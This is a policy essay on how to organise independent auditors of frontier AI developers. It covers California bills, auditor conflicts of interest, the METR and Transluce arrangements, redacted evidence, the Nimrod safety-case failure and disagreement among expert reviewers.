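California legislators have considered two ways of organising auditors. SB 813 would have relied on private certifiers approved by the state. Certifiers that compete for customers have a reason to be lenient, so the scheme would have depended heavily on how readily the state withdrew its approval. AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would, as introduced, have made auditors register with a state agency before carrying out any AI audit that state law required, and given the public a way to report misconduct. A register helps a regulator exclude bad auditors, but it doesn't set how much evidence the others should demand.

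Scott Singer and colleagues write in *Trust but Verify* that California will need a stronger supply of evaluators as it puts SB 53 into practice. The federal government may need them sooner. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. A developer could hire an auditor by then on terms like Transluce's or on terms like METR's at Anthropic, and the two sets of terms would produce very different audits.

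### Reviewers who depend on the company

An auditor that needs repeat business has a reason to please the client. Developers already pay the laboratories that examine their products under Common Criteria, and companies pay their own accountants.

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire pollution auditors (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*). Under the usual system, the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

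Measuring smoke is much easier than judging an AI safety case, so repeating a few measurements would catch fewer bad auditors in AI. But assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund should work well for AI too, so under the illustrative standard the regulator chooses the auditor.

METR and Transluce avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR accepted only free use of Anthropic's models for its autumn study of automated research. The study took eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews. Relying on charity limits how many such studies anyone can do.

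Auditors can also depend on a company in ways that don't involve money. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. Gyges's better argument is that Anthropic can take back whatever authority it gives METR. A month later Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings, which answers part of the criticism, but only a law could stop the company from ending the arrangement. Anthropic planned to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

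### Redacted evidence

Anthropic redacted much of the key evidence from the autumn study. METR had the right to say so, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December because the information could help competitors and speed up their work. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing.

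Anthropic's reason is respectable, since details of how to speed up AI research could make the danger worse. Redactions had mattered much less earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. But as models get more powerful, evidence about their danger may increasingly also reveal how to build them.

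Someone outside the company should therefore see all the evidence, even if the public can't. OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce sends the unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is better than nothing but keeps them within OpenAI. For Class 3, the developer should have to show the unredacted case to the regulator and both review teams, and evidence withheld from any of them should not count.

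### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had reached a very hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for it between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave's investigation for the British government, concluded that a competent safety case would have revealed the danger. The people who wrote and approved the actual case assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for more than 30 years, and they treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems handed over the case with about 40% of the hazards still open and another 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer.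 The independent adviser didn't stop the case from going through.

An AI developer could easily make the same assumption about a new model because earlier ones caused no disaster. An auditor could have counted the Nimrod's open hazards, but may not be able to correct a developer's belief that its model is safe. Under the illustrative standard, the developer would have to publish the number of open hazards for its model, and a single one in Class 3 would trigger the default.

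Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would look for dangers instead of reassurance. Clymer and colleagues later suggested that AI regulators read a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. The challengers whom Barrett and colleagues recommend would do much the same job without a second document.

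### When expert judges disagree

Honest, independent reviewers can still disagree about whether an argument is good enough. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured something similar by asking judges to choose between two AI safety research proposals. Across 92 pairs, the best AI model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, the model's true rate could be anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 70%. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang repeated the test in November. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

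The study suggests that experts will differ on an audit's final judgment, whether the evidence is enough, and that regulators shouldn't yet leave that judgment to a model. It doesn't show that auditors would be wrong about 23% of safety cases, because the experts' labels were opinions and nobody knows which proposals would have turned out better. Choosing the more promising proposal is also partly a matter of taste, as the study's name suggests, while much of an auditor's work is checking facts against records, which AI models may do very well.

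That is a problem for Barrett and colleagues' idea of having language models play a panel of experts and estimate how likely each part of a safety case is to be true. They hope this would make the estimates easier to reproduce, but a panel of models with poor judgment could give the same wrong answer every time.

Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer judged safety cases correctly 77% of the time and that their mistakes were independent. One reviewer would approve 23% of the bad cases. Requiring approval from two reviewers would reduce that to about 5%, but would also reject about 41% of the good cases. A regulator might accept that many mistaken refusals for a system that could help start a pandemic, but holding up two in five harmless file-editing agents would be unreasonable.
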